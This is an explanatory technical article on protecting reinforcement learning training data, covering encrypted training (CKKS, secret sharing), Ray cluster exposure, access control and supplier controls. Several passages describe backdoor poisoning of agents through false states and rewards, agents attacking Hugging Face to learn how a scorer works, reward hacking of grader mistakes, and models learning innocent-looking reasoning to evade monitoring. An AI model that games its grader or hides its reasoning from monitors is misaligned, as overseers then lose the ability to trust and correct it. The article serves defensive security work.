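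*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack takes control of the small security processor inside the chip and reads out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. A firm using older AMD servers therefore can't rely on physical security alone to protect that secret.

Protected hardware may take years to replace. MeriTalk reports that the NSA's December 2026 advice for national security systems prioritizes quantum-resistant signatures in firmware and in the hardware that other checks depend on, because owners may be unable to update these after purchase. A firm can replace its own dataset signatures in an afternoon, but it can't replace the manufacturer's key inside a processor it rents.

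### An intruder who runs an authorized job

All of these protections depend on telling permitted programs from others, and a job submitted by an intruder runs as a permitted program. Even a protected virtual machine wouldn't have helped on the exposed Ray clusters. Ray had started as intended, so the attestation report would have been correct, and the intruder's job would have run inside the protected machine.

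From there the intruder could read the buffer and send it out over an encrypted connection, making the theft harder for a network monitor to detect. If the job could also request signatures, the intruder could get valid ones for false rewards. The hash tree would then include those rewards, and every later check would pass.

The firm can limit the damage from a break-in by keeping each robot's signing key in a hardware module, where an intruder can use the key while inside but can't copy it. Once the firm has removed the intruder and knows when the break-in began, it can discard every batch signed since then and keep the older ones. If the key were in an ordinary file, the intruder could copy it and go on signing false batches from anywhere until the firm replaced it. The intruder could also backdate false batches, unless the firm had kept the earlier signed roots somewhere the intruder couldn't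 reach.

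## Can an agent learn from data that stays encrypted?

A rented machine that could train on ciphertext would never need the key. The warehouse firm could send a cloud company encrypted images and rewards and get back an encrypted policy that only the firm could decrypt. Researchers have done this for small tasks, but training is much slower than on unencrypted data.

### Feeding ciphertext to the network

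The simplest approach is to encrypt each state with an ordinary cipher and give the ciphertext to the network as if it were a picture. Jesu, Darvariu and colleagues tried this in *Reinforcement Learning on Encrypted Data* (2021) with a DQN agent in MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation tasks. The agent had to cross an empty room, and its reward was close to 1 if it reached the goal quickly. The replay buffer stored states only in encrypted form, but the rewards stayed unencrypted.

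The experiment compared two ways of using AES. In ECB mode, the same 16 bytes always produce the same ciphertext under a given key. In CBC mode, each encryption starts from a fresh random value, so the same state produces different ciphertext each time. The table shows the average reward after training, over ten runs.

| Room | Unencrypted | AES-ECB | AES-CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
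| 6 by 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 8 by 8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 16 by 16 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Jesu and colleagues write that ECB improved performance in every setting, but with the padding used here, it did slightly worse than no encryption in the largest room. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so ECB probably had no real effect.

ECB worked because the task was tiny. A 5 by 5 room has nine cells inside its outer walls, and the agent can face four ways, so there are at most 36 states. Each state takes nine bytes, which fit in a single AES block. ECB therefore always encrypts a given state to the same ciphertext, and the network only has to memorize a good move for each one.

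A cloud operator can exploit the same regularity. By noting which code names follow which, the operator can map how the cells connect without decrypting anything. In the warehouse, that map would be the floor plan. The operator can also locate the goal from the unencrypted rewards.

Security engineers prefer CBC to ECB because it hides these repetitions, but this also leaves the network with no patterns to recognize. The CBC agents still did better than an agent moving at random. They may have learned which moves bring more reward on average, regardless of the agent's position.

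Even ECB would probably fail on the warehouse's camera images. A slight change in the light alters the pixels, and every altered block encrypts to something unrelated. Two encrypted pictures of the same aisle would have almost nothing in common, so the network couldn't apply what it had learned from one to the other.

Jesu and colleagues also tried LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight sensor readings. They rounded each reading to one of 256 values, which still left $2^{64}$ possible states. No agent learned to land, including the one with unencrypted states, so the test doesn't show that encryption caused the failure.

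### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers and get results that decrypt to the correct sums and products. The server can therefore do the ordinary arithmetic of training without seeing any of the numbers. This works even though the same number encrypts differently each time, as in CBC mode, because the network doesn't have to find patterns in the ciphertext.

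Most work on encrypted reinforcement learning uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. A toy version with small numbers shows the idea, though it would be trivial to break. Suppose the secret key is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100,000, like an odometer. To encrypt 0.75, the client takes four steps.

1. Multiply by a scaling factor of 1,000 to get the whole number 750.
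2. Add a small random error, say 2, to get 752.
3. Pick a random number, say 31,415, and multiply it by the key. The result, 219,905, wraps around to 19,905.
4. Subtract 19,905 from 752. The result wraps around to 80,847.

The ciphertext is the pair (31,415, 80,847). To decrypt it, the client multiplies the first number by the key and adds the second, which gives 100,752. This wraps around to 752, which represents 0.752.

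Encrypting 0.2 the same way, with an error of −1 and the random number 27,182, gives (27,182, 9,925). The server adds the two pairs without the key and gets (58,597, 90,772). The client decrypts this to 951, which represents 0.951, while the true sum is 0.95.

The errors make the answers slightly wrong, but security depends on them. Without them, anyone who knew what a few ciphertexts contained could solve for the key. Real CKKS also replaces each number in the pair with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients. Finding the key then means solving a problem called Ring Learning With Errors, which *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) describes as resistant to quantum computers.

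Multiplication is harder than addition. Two numbers scaled by 1,000 have a product scaled by 1,000,000. Here the product would be 752 × 199 = 149,648, which is past the wraparound point and so would decrypt to nonsense. CKKS therefore starts with a much higher wraparound point, called the modulus. After each multiplication, the server divides by the scaling factor to return to the original scale, and the modulus shrinks by about the same factor. Eventually the modulus is too small for another multiplication. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications in a row it can take.

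Bootstrapping raises a used-up ciphertext to a higher level so that the server can continue computing. It is slow and uses several multiplications itself. Suh, Jang and colleagues (2025) write in *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* that it also resets the accumulated error, but Pirillo and Colombo write that in CKKS it doesn't. The mathematics in the first paper supports Pirillo and Colombo, because it treats bootstrapping as one more source of error.

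### Why a maximum is difficult

TD(0), one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, suits CKKS well. It keeps a table with one value for each state, $V(s)$, which estimates the total reward to expect from there under the current policy. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suh and Tanaka (2021), in *Encrypted Value Iteration and Temporal Difference Learning over Leveled Homomorphic Encryption*, multiply out the brackets so that a server can work with five ciphertexts:

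$$c_V + c_\alpha c_r + c_\alpha c_\gamma c_{V'} - c_\alpha c_V.$$

This contains only sums and products, and the longest product has three factors, so the server needs two multiplications in a row.

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, needs the largest of several values, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and a server can't see which ciphertext holds the largest number. It can't easily calculate the answer either. The larger of $x$ and $y$ is

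$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x + y + |x-y|\big),$$

and the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Sums and products can produce only polynomials, which are smooth. A polynomial can come close to the corner, but a closer fit takes more multiplications. Deep networks make this worse, because the usual activation function, ReLU, outputs the larger of its input and zero. A DQN therefore contains a maximum at every hidden unit as well as the one in its target.

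In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), Suh and Tanaka identify these comparisons as a key obstacle to encrypted training, whether the agent learns from a model of its environment, a simulator or recorded data.

One workaround is to send the encrypted Q-values back to the client, which decrypts them, takes the maximum and encrypts the result, but the client then has to stay connected throughout training. Another is to use SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. Suh and Tanaka (2020), in *SARSA(0) Reinforcement Learning over Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, applied SARSA to balancing a pole and had to modify the algorithm because encryption delayed the updates. The client still has to compare decrypted values whenever it needs the best action, but that is quick.

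### How Z-learning avoids the maximum

Z-learning works with costs, so the agent looks for a minimum instead of a maximum. A minimum is just as hard to compute on ciphertext, but Z-learning changes the task a little so that the agent doesn't need to make comparisons. Suh and colleagues give the derivation.

Start with a default policy $b(a \mid s)$, such as choosing every direction equally often. The agent pays the ordinary cost $C(s,a)$ of each action, plus a penalty for departing from the default. If $V(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state onwards, the agent should choose the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

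$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[C(s,a) + V(s') + \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent would put all its probability on the cheapest action, and finding that action requires a comparison. With the penalty, it does better to spread its probability, giving each action a share proportional to $b(a \mid s)\,e^{-(C(s,a)+V(s'))/\lambda}$. Putting this policy back into the sum gives the lowest cost from $s$:

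$$V(s) = -\lambda \log \sum_a b(a \mid s)\, e^{-(C(s,a)+V(s'))/\lambda}.$$

Now define $z(s) = e^{-V(s)/\lambda}$, which is large for states with a low expected cost. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving

$$z(s) = \sum_a b(a \mid s)\, e^{-C(s,a)/\lambda}\, z(s').$$

The minimum is now a weighted sum. The client can calculate the weights before encrypting them, so the server only has to multiply and add.

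This works only if each action has a predictable result, future costs count in full, and the agent can reach an end state from anywhere. A robot in an empty warehouse comes close to meeting these conditions, but one that has to avoid people doesn't. The resulting policy is also the best one for the task with the penalty, not for the original task. Reducing $\lambda$ brings the two closer, but it also makes the values of $z$ very small. With a cost of 0.5 per step and $\lambda = 0.05$, each step multiplies $z$ by about 0.000045, so after ten steps $z$ would be too small to distinguish from the encryption error.

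#### One update by hand

A client that has no model of its environment can learn from individual moves instead. With $\lambda = 1$, and $l$ for the cost of the move, the Z-learning update is

$$Z(s) \leftarrow Z(s) + \alpha\,[\,e^{-l} Z(s') - Z(s)\,].$$

Suppose $Z(s) = 0.4$, $Z(s') = 0.8$, the move cost 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The client works out that $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607. With the toy scaling factor of 1,000, and leaving out the random errors, the four numbers become 400, 800, 607 and 100. The server then performs this calculation on their ciphertexts:

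1. 607 × 800 = 485,600, which it scales back to 486.
2. 486 − 400 = 86.
3. 100 × 86 = 8,600, which it scales back to 9.
4. 400 + 9 = 409.

The client decrypts the answer as 0.409. The exact value is 0.4085, so rounding introduced an error of 0.0005. A real system would use a much larger scaling factor to reduce this error. The value of $s$ has gone up because a move with a fairly small penalty led from it to a better state.

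In the 2021 version, Suh and Tanaka encrypted the cost itself and had the server approximate the exponential with a Taylor series, a sum of powers. The extra multiplications required a modulus of about 441 bits, compared with 219 for TD(0). Having the client calculate the exponential first takes much less computation.

### How much the errors matter

An error that entered at every update could, in principle, build up until the policy was useless. Suh and Tanaka proved that this doesn't happen in value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates every state's value from a model of the environment. In their version the server calculates the Q-values, and the client decrypts them and takes the maximum. If encryption changes each Q-value by at most $\varepsilon$ (here the size of the error, not a privacy budget), the final values are wrong by at most

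$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each round shrinks the existing error by the factor $\gamma$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the total error can't exceed $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots$, which adds up to this limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of one in a million per round gives a final error of at most one in ten thousand. An error that small can change the robot's choice only where two actions are almost equally good. If the algorithm updates one state at a time, the limit is multiplied by $M$, the number of updates needed to cover every state.

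Suh and Tanaka had no such proof for TD(0). The usual proofs require the noise to fade over time, but encryption error stays the same size. Instead, they ran TD(0), SARSA and Z-learning on a grid with 36 states, one goal and three traps, keeping an unencrypted copy of the table for comparison. The differences between the encrypted and unencrypted tables stayed very small in all three cases.

The simulations used standard 128-bit security, a realistic level, but outsourced very little computation to the cloud. For every update, the client encrypted the inputs, sent them to the cloud and decrypted the answer, which takes far more work than doing the few outsourced multiplications itself. Suh and Tanaka acknowledge that these tasks don't really need a cloud, and suggest using encryption for larger calculations that require less communication.

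#### Training without the client's help

The 2025 system by Suh and colleagues comes closer to that. The client encrypts a complete model of its environment, sends it once and can then disconnect. The server repeats the weighted-sum calculation, bootstrapping the ciphertext after every round, and returns the result at the end. The proof again shows that the error stays within a fixed limit.

The running times are discouraging. In the table, $N$ is the size of the polynomials, and a larger $N$ gives more security.

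| States, not counting the goal | $N$ | Average time per round | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 8 seconds | 0.06% |
| 7 | 128 | 32 seconds | 0.13% |
| 3 | 256 | 42 seconds | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 34 minutes | 0.43% |

Each experiment ran for 50 rounds, so the last one took about 28 hours to solve a problem with three states. Without encryption, each round would need only nine multiplications and a few additions. The 2021 simulations used an $N$ of 8,192 or more, and Suh and colleagues leave practical security to later work. They wrote their own encryption software and expect to make it faster, so the results are better evidence that the method gives correct answers than of its minimum running time.

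#### How large the data become

Encryption also makes the data much bigger. With the 2021 settings for TD(0), one ciphertext takes about 450 KB. It can hold up to 4,096 numbers, which the server processes all at once, but it takes up the same space even if it holds only a single 4-byte reward.

Images use the space in a ciphertext better. A warehouse image has 7,056 pixels, so it would fit in two ciphertexts totaling 0.9 MB. The firm's million images would grow from 7 GB to about 900 GB, which would take two hours to send over a gigabit connection instead of a minute. A deep network needs many more multiplications in a row than TD(0), so it would need larger ciphertexts or frequent bootstrapping.

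### Deep reinforcement learning on ciphertext

In 2025, a team at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* a system that trains a deep reinforcement learning agent on encrypted data. Hoang Dinh, Diep N. Nguyen and Hieu Nguyen led the project, working with Kristin Lauter of Meta and Miran Kim of Hanyang University, a co-inventor of CKKS.

The user encrypts all the information about the environment and sends it to the server, which learns from the ciphertext and returns an encrypted decision. The user decrypts the decision, carries it out, and sends back the encrypted result. This repeats until the agent performs well enough. A warehouse robot trained this way would have to wait for a calculation on encrypted data before each move, a delay that is easier to tolerate in a simulator than on a working robot.

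The main technical advance is a version of Adam, a popular method for updating a network's weights, that works on encrypted data. For each weight $\theta$, ordinary Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight a step suited to its usual gradients. CKKS can't divide or take square roots directly, and a polynomial approximates $1/\sqrt{v}$ poorly near zero, where the curve shoots upward. Gradients can be close to zero for long stretches when rewards are rare, so this is a serious problem for reinforcement learning. The redesigned optimizer no longer needs a high-degree polynomial for this step.

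UTS reports that the encrypted agent performed within 10% of an unencrypted one. Its announcement doesn't name the tasks or give running times, which makes the result hard to judge. A 10% loss would be impressive on an Atari game played from the screen, but much less impressive on a simple task like balancing a pole. If encrypted training takes months, a firm may prefer another kind of protection even if the encrypted agent performs as well as an unencrypted one.

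#### Was it the first?

UTS calls this the world's first deep reinforcement learning system enabled by fully homomorphic encryption, the kind that allows unlimited additions and multiplications. The claim is doubtful when stated this broadly, because Ratha (2024) had already proposed combining reinforcement learning with fully homomorphic encryption to steer drones from live video. A BRAC University thesis, *Implementation of real-time learning on homomorphically encrypted visual inputs*, also describes two deep reinforcement learning agents for encrypted images.

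Work on simpler agents or related problems also overlaps with the UTS system. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption in Cloud Computing Infrastructures* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2020) addressed cloud services that learn from users' private data. *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence-based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model via Homomorphic Encryption* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Running a finished policy on encrypted inputs is much easier than training one, because training adds gradients and weight updates. The UTS system may well be the first to train a deep agent with an adaptive optimizer like Adam entirely on ciphertext, which is a narrower achievement than the announcement suggests.

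#### How long would the warehouse wait?

Encrypted training of ordinary networks has also improved. In Pirillo and Colombo's system, each layer learns from its own error signal rather than one passed back through the whole network, which keeps the chain of multiplications short. Their networks classified images and tabular data about as accurately as unencrypted ones, and trained up to 8.83 times faster than earlier encrypted systems. The networks learned from fixed, labelled data, so they didn't have to compute the maximum used in Q-learning or act between updates.

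*Encrypted Machine Learning*, a talk from Michigan State University, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of reinforcement learning. At that rate, an update that takes one millisecond unencrypted would take 10 seconds encrypted, and a million updates would take about 116 days. Protected hardware slowed the training of large models by only 11–24% in the tests described earlier, but the firm must trust the chip's manufacturer.

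DQN's replay buffer adds no further difficulty, because DQN draws transitions at random by their position and the server can pick a batch without reading them. Prioritized sampling, which favours transitions with large errors, would again need comparisons.

### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. It can compute a maximum, but the parties have to exchange many messages.

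A common form is secret sharing. To share a reward of 1, a robot could send the random number 5,317 to server A and −5,316 to server B. In real systems the numbers wrap around, as in the toy cipher, so that either share alone reveals nothing. To add two shared numbers, each server adds the shares it holds, without sending anything to the other.

To multiply, they need some random numbers that somebody has shared between them in advance. Suppose they hold shares of $x = 6$ and $y = 7$, and also of $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and the product $ab = 6$. They reveal to each other $x - a = 4$ and $y - b = 4$, which gives nothing away because neither server knows $a$ or $b$. They can then use

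$$xy = ab + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b) = 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42,$$

and each server works out its share of the answer by itself. The servers must never reuse $a$ and $b$. For comparisons they work through the numbers' binary digits, which takes several rounds of messages but gives an exact answer. Q-learning and ReLU can therefore run without a polynomial approximation.

Researchers have applied this to reinforcement learning since 2008, when Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright's *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* considered several agents that learn together while keeping their states, actions and rewards private from each other. According to *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Computing for Outsourced Policy Iteration with Attempt Records* (2025), homomorphic encryption takes more computing power, while secret sharing takes much more communication.

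The amount of communication a DQN needs depends on its network's design. The original DQN makes about 3 million multiplications to process one observation. If each share takes 8 bytes, the servers send 32 bytes per multiplication, or about 3 GB for a batch of 32 observations. Masking each input and weight only once per layer cuts this to about 30 MB. That covers only the network's estimates, not the comparisons or the weight updates.

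Message delay may matter more than the volume of data sent. If an update takes 100 rounds of messages and each round takes 10 milliseconds, the servers wait one second per update, or nearly 12 days over a million updates. These rough assumptions suggest that secret sharing could be several times faster than homomorphic encryption for a network of this size. Placing the servers in the same building would reduce the delay but make it easier for one intruder or operator to reach both.

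The method depends on keeping the shares apart. If servers A and B belong to the same cloud company, that company can add the shares together and read everything. The warehouse firm could run one of the servers itself, but it would then have to do much of the computing it wanted to outsource.

### What the server can still see

None of these methods hides everything from the machine that does the training.

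| Method | What remains visible |
|---|---|
| States encrypted with AES-ECB | Repeated states, the order they come in, actions and rewards |
| Homomorphic encryption with the client taking part | The algorithm, and the number and timing of updates |
| Homomorphic encryption of a whole model | The size of the model and the number of rounds |
| Secret sharing | The network's design and the timing of messages, or everything if the servers collude |

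The number of updates can be sensitive. If each robot sends one for every move, the cloud operator can tell when the warehouse is busy. The firm can hide this by adding dummy records to keep the total rate constant, though this requires more encrypted computation. Suh and Tanaka suggest a similar way to disguise the algorithm, which is to add encrypted zeros and multiply by encrypted ones. These extra steps change the calculation but not the answer.

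Some systems reveal more information in order to run faster. In the outsourced policy iteration system from 2025, the server combines records from many users and counts how often they took each action in each state. To do this with encrypted states, it has to identify which ones match. Users' ciphertexts initially hide these matches, but with the owners' permission the server converts them into a form that reveals which values are equal. The paper reports speeds similar to those of unencrypted learning. However, the server gains the same kind of information that made AES-ECB unsafe, and can use it to infer which states are common and perhaps which ones lead to which. Users also have to trust a central authority that holds everyone's keys.

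The finished policy also leaks information about its training data. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* points out that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can stop an attacker from reconstructing records during training but don't stop membership inference. The cloud operator can't run that attack while the policy and its decisions stay encrypted. But the firm has to decrypt the decisions to move its robots, so it would also need differential privacy.

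### Why false data go unnoticed

A false reward can be encrypted like a true one, and the server will include it in its calculation. The resulting policy will be almost the same as one trained on the unencrypted records, and will include any backdoor planted in them.

The server can't easily look for suspicious records either. Even a simple test, such as whether a reward lies between −1 and 1, requires a comparison, and the server can't read the result without help from a key holder. Secret sharing makes the comparison possible, but the false rewards in the Atari backdoor attack would have passed this test.

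Homomorphic encryption also gives a dishonest server a new way to tamper. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext (31,415, 80,847) stood for 0.752. If the server reverses the sign of both numbers, it gets (68,585, 19,153) after wraparound, which decrypts to −0.752. The server can therefore turn a reward into a penalty without knowing the key or the reward. Authenticated encryption would reject the altered ciphertext, but it would also reject every legitimate sum and product, because homomorphic encryption is designed to let the server change ciphertexts.

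Suh and Tanaka leave this risk aside and assume that the cloud follows its instructions but tries to read the data. That assumption may be reasonable for a well-known cloud company under contract, but not for a server that an intruder controls, like the exposed Ray clusters.

The robots' signatures can reveal whether anyone swapped ciphertexts on the way to the server, but they don't cover what the server calculates afterwards. The client could check a small task like TD(0) by repeating a random sample of the updates itself. For a deep network that took months to train on ciphertext, repeating the work even without encryption would mean running much of the training that the firm had outsourced. The firm can check the records most easily before the robots encrypt them, while it can still read the images and compare the rewards with what happened on the warehouse floor.

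## Who and what should be allowed to read or write the data?

Some people and programs must be able to read records to check them before encryption, and each gives an intruder a possible way in. Access control has two parts. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or a robot's certificate. Authorization decides what that person or program may do. Once an intruder passes authentication with a stolen password, only authorization limits the damage.

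Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access its task needs. Firms usually apply it through role-based access, which attaches permissions to roles such as "learner" or "researcher" and gives each account a role. When an engineer changes teams, the firm changes the role on their account instead of dozens of separate permissions. Separation of duties splits a risky task between accounts so that no single account can complete it. For instance, an engineer who edits the grader can't also approve the edit.

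The NSA guidance recommends classifying data by sensitivity before setting permissions, and generally putting an AI system's output in the same class as its input. The warehouse firm would then have to protect the trained policy as carefully as the camera images. This is reasonable because a policy can reveal a floor plan, but it is awkward to do when every robot carries a copy.

### A permission table for the warehouse

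In many systems the actor writes the whole transition, including the reward. Suppose the warehouse firm instead has the robot write only the images and actions, while a separate reward service runs the grader and writes each reward to a second store under the same record number. The service calculates rewards from barcode scanners at the delivery points and collision sensors on the shelves, so the rewards don't depend on the robot's own report.

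| Who or what | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The current policy | New images and actions, at a limited rate |
| Reward service | Scanner and sensor data, record numbers | One reward per record, with no later changes |
| Learner | Images, actions and rewards | New policies |
| Buffer server | Everything it stores | Nothing, except to delete the oldest records |
| Researcher | Samples, through logged requests | Proposed corrections, which a colleague approves |
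| Grader maintainer | Grader code and its tests | Proposed changes, which a colleague approves |
| Supplier | A disguised sample, if any | A delivery area separate from the training data |
| The agent | What its sensors or tools show it | Its own actions, but never grader code or answers |

A robot that can only append to the buffer can't alter old records or see what other robots recorded, so someone who hijacks it gets one camera feed and the policy. But the buffer keeps only the latest million transitions, so a hijacked robot that could append 1,000 a second would push out every genuine record in 17 minutes. If ten robots are each limited to one transition a second, a hijacked one can fill only a tenth of the buffer. That may still be enough for a backdoor, because in about five and a half hours the robot could add 20,000 false states, the number altered in the Atari experiments.

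Those experiments also used false rewards, which the robot can no longer write. Separating the reward service therefore blocks attacks that need to control both states and rewards through a single robot's account. It doesn't block the Daze attack, which changes what happens after an action but not the rewards. It also doesn't stop someone on the warehouse floor from scanning the same box twenty times, unless the grader checks for repeats.

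Read-only access for the learner protects the stored records but not the copies it reads, which a tampered buffer library like TrojanentRL can still change. Because the stored records remain intact, the firm can install clean code and retrain without discarding its data. Prioritized sampling requires an exception, because the learner has to update each record's priority. The firm can keep priorities in a separate table and cap their values, so that a hijacked learner can't make a few records dominate training.

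Researchers need to read the data to find out, for example, why a robot keeps hitting a shelf, but the system can limit how much each request returns. If the limit is 1,000 records, a thief with a researcher's password needs 1,000 requests to copy a buffer of a million records, which gives whoever reviews the access logs a chance to notice. The limit should count records, not bytes, because all million rewards fit in 4 MB and a byte limit could let a thief copy them in a few requests. Neither kind of limit will stop an insider who wants one particular image.

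#### What wide read access has exposed

OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report republished by NDTV. The company replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. The shared repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

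In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Insiders can steal data without breaking in. In January, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material, NDTV reports. Narrower permissions would limit what an intruder with one stolen account or a dishonest employee could take, but the employee could still take any data the job requires.

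#### Keeping the agent away from its grader

This rule requires no extra work for a warehouse robot that can only steer and lift. For an agent that runs code, the grader should be on another machine, which receives the finished work and sends the score to the learner. The grader's code needs as much protection as the answers, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Even if the grader is perfectly hidden, its scores reveal a little about how it works. Over many attempts, training can find and reinforce whatever mistakes the grader makes.

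Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader that penalized suspicious reasoning could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make the model harder to monitor. The guidelines also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents later edits but would also preserve any false entry written by an agent.

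### Ray's shared token

Such a table can be hard to enforce. Ray's designers, for example, relied on a trusted network instead of a login. Version 2.52, released in November 2025, added what Anyscale called the first built-in authentication layer for Ray's dashboard and internal interfaces. Every request must include a token, a secret string that works like a shared password.

Ray's *Token Authentication*, which describes the design of the change, gives the default setting as "disabled", although Anyscale announced that the change made "secure-by-default the new norm". A firm that upgraded without changing that setting still had an open cluster.

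GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists that default as a critical flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351*, the organization behind the CVE catalogue later rejected the entry because it decided that the default wasn't a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, the older entry for Ray's open interface. GitLab still displayed the rejected entry in May 2026, and its warning about the default was accurate despite the rejection.

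The default has since changed for some users. In August 2026 Anyscale said it was working toward turning the login on by default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 does this for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. Someone who starts a cluster's main machine by hand without a token still gets an open cluster and a warning in the log. Version 2.61 extends the login to every cluster, and starting the main machine by hand fails if there is no token.

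In mid-November 2026, the documentation for the current release still listed what users should prepare before upgrading to 2.61. Multi-machine clusters, like many that the ShadowRay attackers hijacked, were therefore probably still open by default. Older installations will stay open until their owners upgrade or turn on the login. Owners can also turn the login off.

#### One password for every role

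The token would have kept out attackers who found an open server. But it can't enforce the warehouse table, because the actors, the learner and the researchers all share one token. Anyone who has it can submit a job that runs any command. By default, Ray stores the token in an unencrypted file, and the token never expires. Unless the firm encrypts the connection, anyone listening on the network can copy the token.

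Ray has a more selective option for clusters that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Each user gets a named account, a role that can cover a single cluster, and a separate token. The example in the documentation grants write access to the whole cluster, so the firm would probably need to put the reward service and the learner in different clusters to separate their access. The firm could also leave the image and reward stores outside Ray, on servers that check each program's role.

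A platform can also enforce the closed network that Ray's users often forgot to set up. Red Hat's OpenShift AI does this by default for Ray clusters. The firm would still need roles inside that network, because a closed network does not protect against an insider or a tampered package.

### Controls that limit a break-in

#### Short-lived credentials

A credential service can replace each program's permanent token with one that names the program's role and expires after an hour. The program then has to prove its identity again to get another. A thief who copies the token can use it for an hour at most, which is too short to add 20,000 false transitions at one a second but long enough to copy the whole dataset. An intruder who stays on the machine may also be able to renew the token as the program does.

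The server has to check the token on every request. If it checks only when a connection opens, a connection like the 22-hour one in the Ray attacks could stay open for most of a day after the token expires.

#### Closed networks and outgoing traffic

The learner needs to connect to the image store, the reward store, the policy store and the services that issue its keys and tokens. The firm can block every other connection, incoming and outgoing. Blocking incoming connections protects against strangers who scan the internet for open servers, and blocking outgoing ones makes it harder for an intruder's job to send data out. The NSA also recommends a zero-trust design, in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network.

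If some outgoing traffic has to remain, the firm can cap its volume. At 1 MB an hour, copying 7 GB of images without compression would take nearly ten months, but copying the rewards would take only four hours and the grader's code seconds. A cap therefore protects the images much better than it protects the small files that determine what the robots learn.

The connections that remain can be weak points. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its testing agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A firm should therefore test its logging service as thoroughly as its training machines, or keep it entirely inside the closed network.

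#### Approval by two people

One hacked account can't change the grader if a second person has to approve the edit. The same rule suits corrections to the dataset, new library versions and changes to permissions. OpenAI's September guidelines apply it to whole training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the written safety argument for each run, and any of them should be able to stop the run.

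The rule fails if the second person approves a change without looking at it, and a harmful edit to a grader may be as small as one minus sign. The warehouse firm could run the old and new graders on the same 10,000 records and show the reviewer every reward that changed. Tools around the training data need review too. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees often modified its sandboxes and didn't always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

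#### Pinned and reviewed libraries

To pin a library, the firm lists the exact version it has reviewed, along with its hash, and its installer rejects anything else. This blocks a tampered update like the one that led to the Mercor breach. It doesn't help if the reviewers missed malicious code in that version, which is quite possible with buffer code that developers rarely read.

Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. When CISA confirmed attacks on Ray in August 2026, Anyscale told users to look for old versions in their lists of pinned libraries, the base images for new machines, and long-running notebooks (interactive coding sessions). Someone at the firm therefore has to follow security warnings and approve urgent updates within days.

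#### Narrow access for suppliers

A simulator supplier doesn't need to see the warehouse's data. The firm can run the simulator in a sandbox with no outgoing connections, which stops it from sending data to the supplier, though the simulator could still return false states. If a supplier needs realistic examples, the firm can provide a masked sample, in which invented but plausible values replace the sensitive ones.

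Suppliers of datasets should put their files in a delivery area that the learner can't read. The firm checks the files there, signs them and copies them into the training store, so that the supplier can't change them afterwards. The NSA also tells buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contain nothing known to be compromised. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned records can honestly sign this certificate, because it covers only known compromises.

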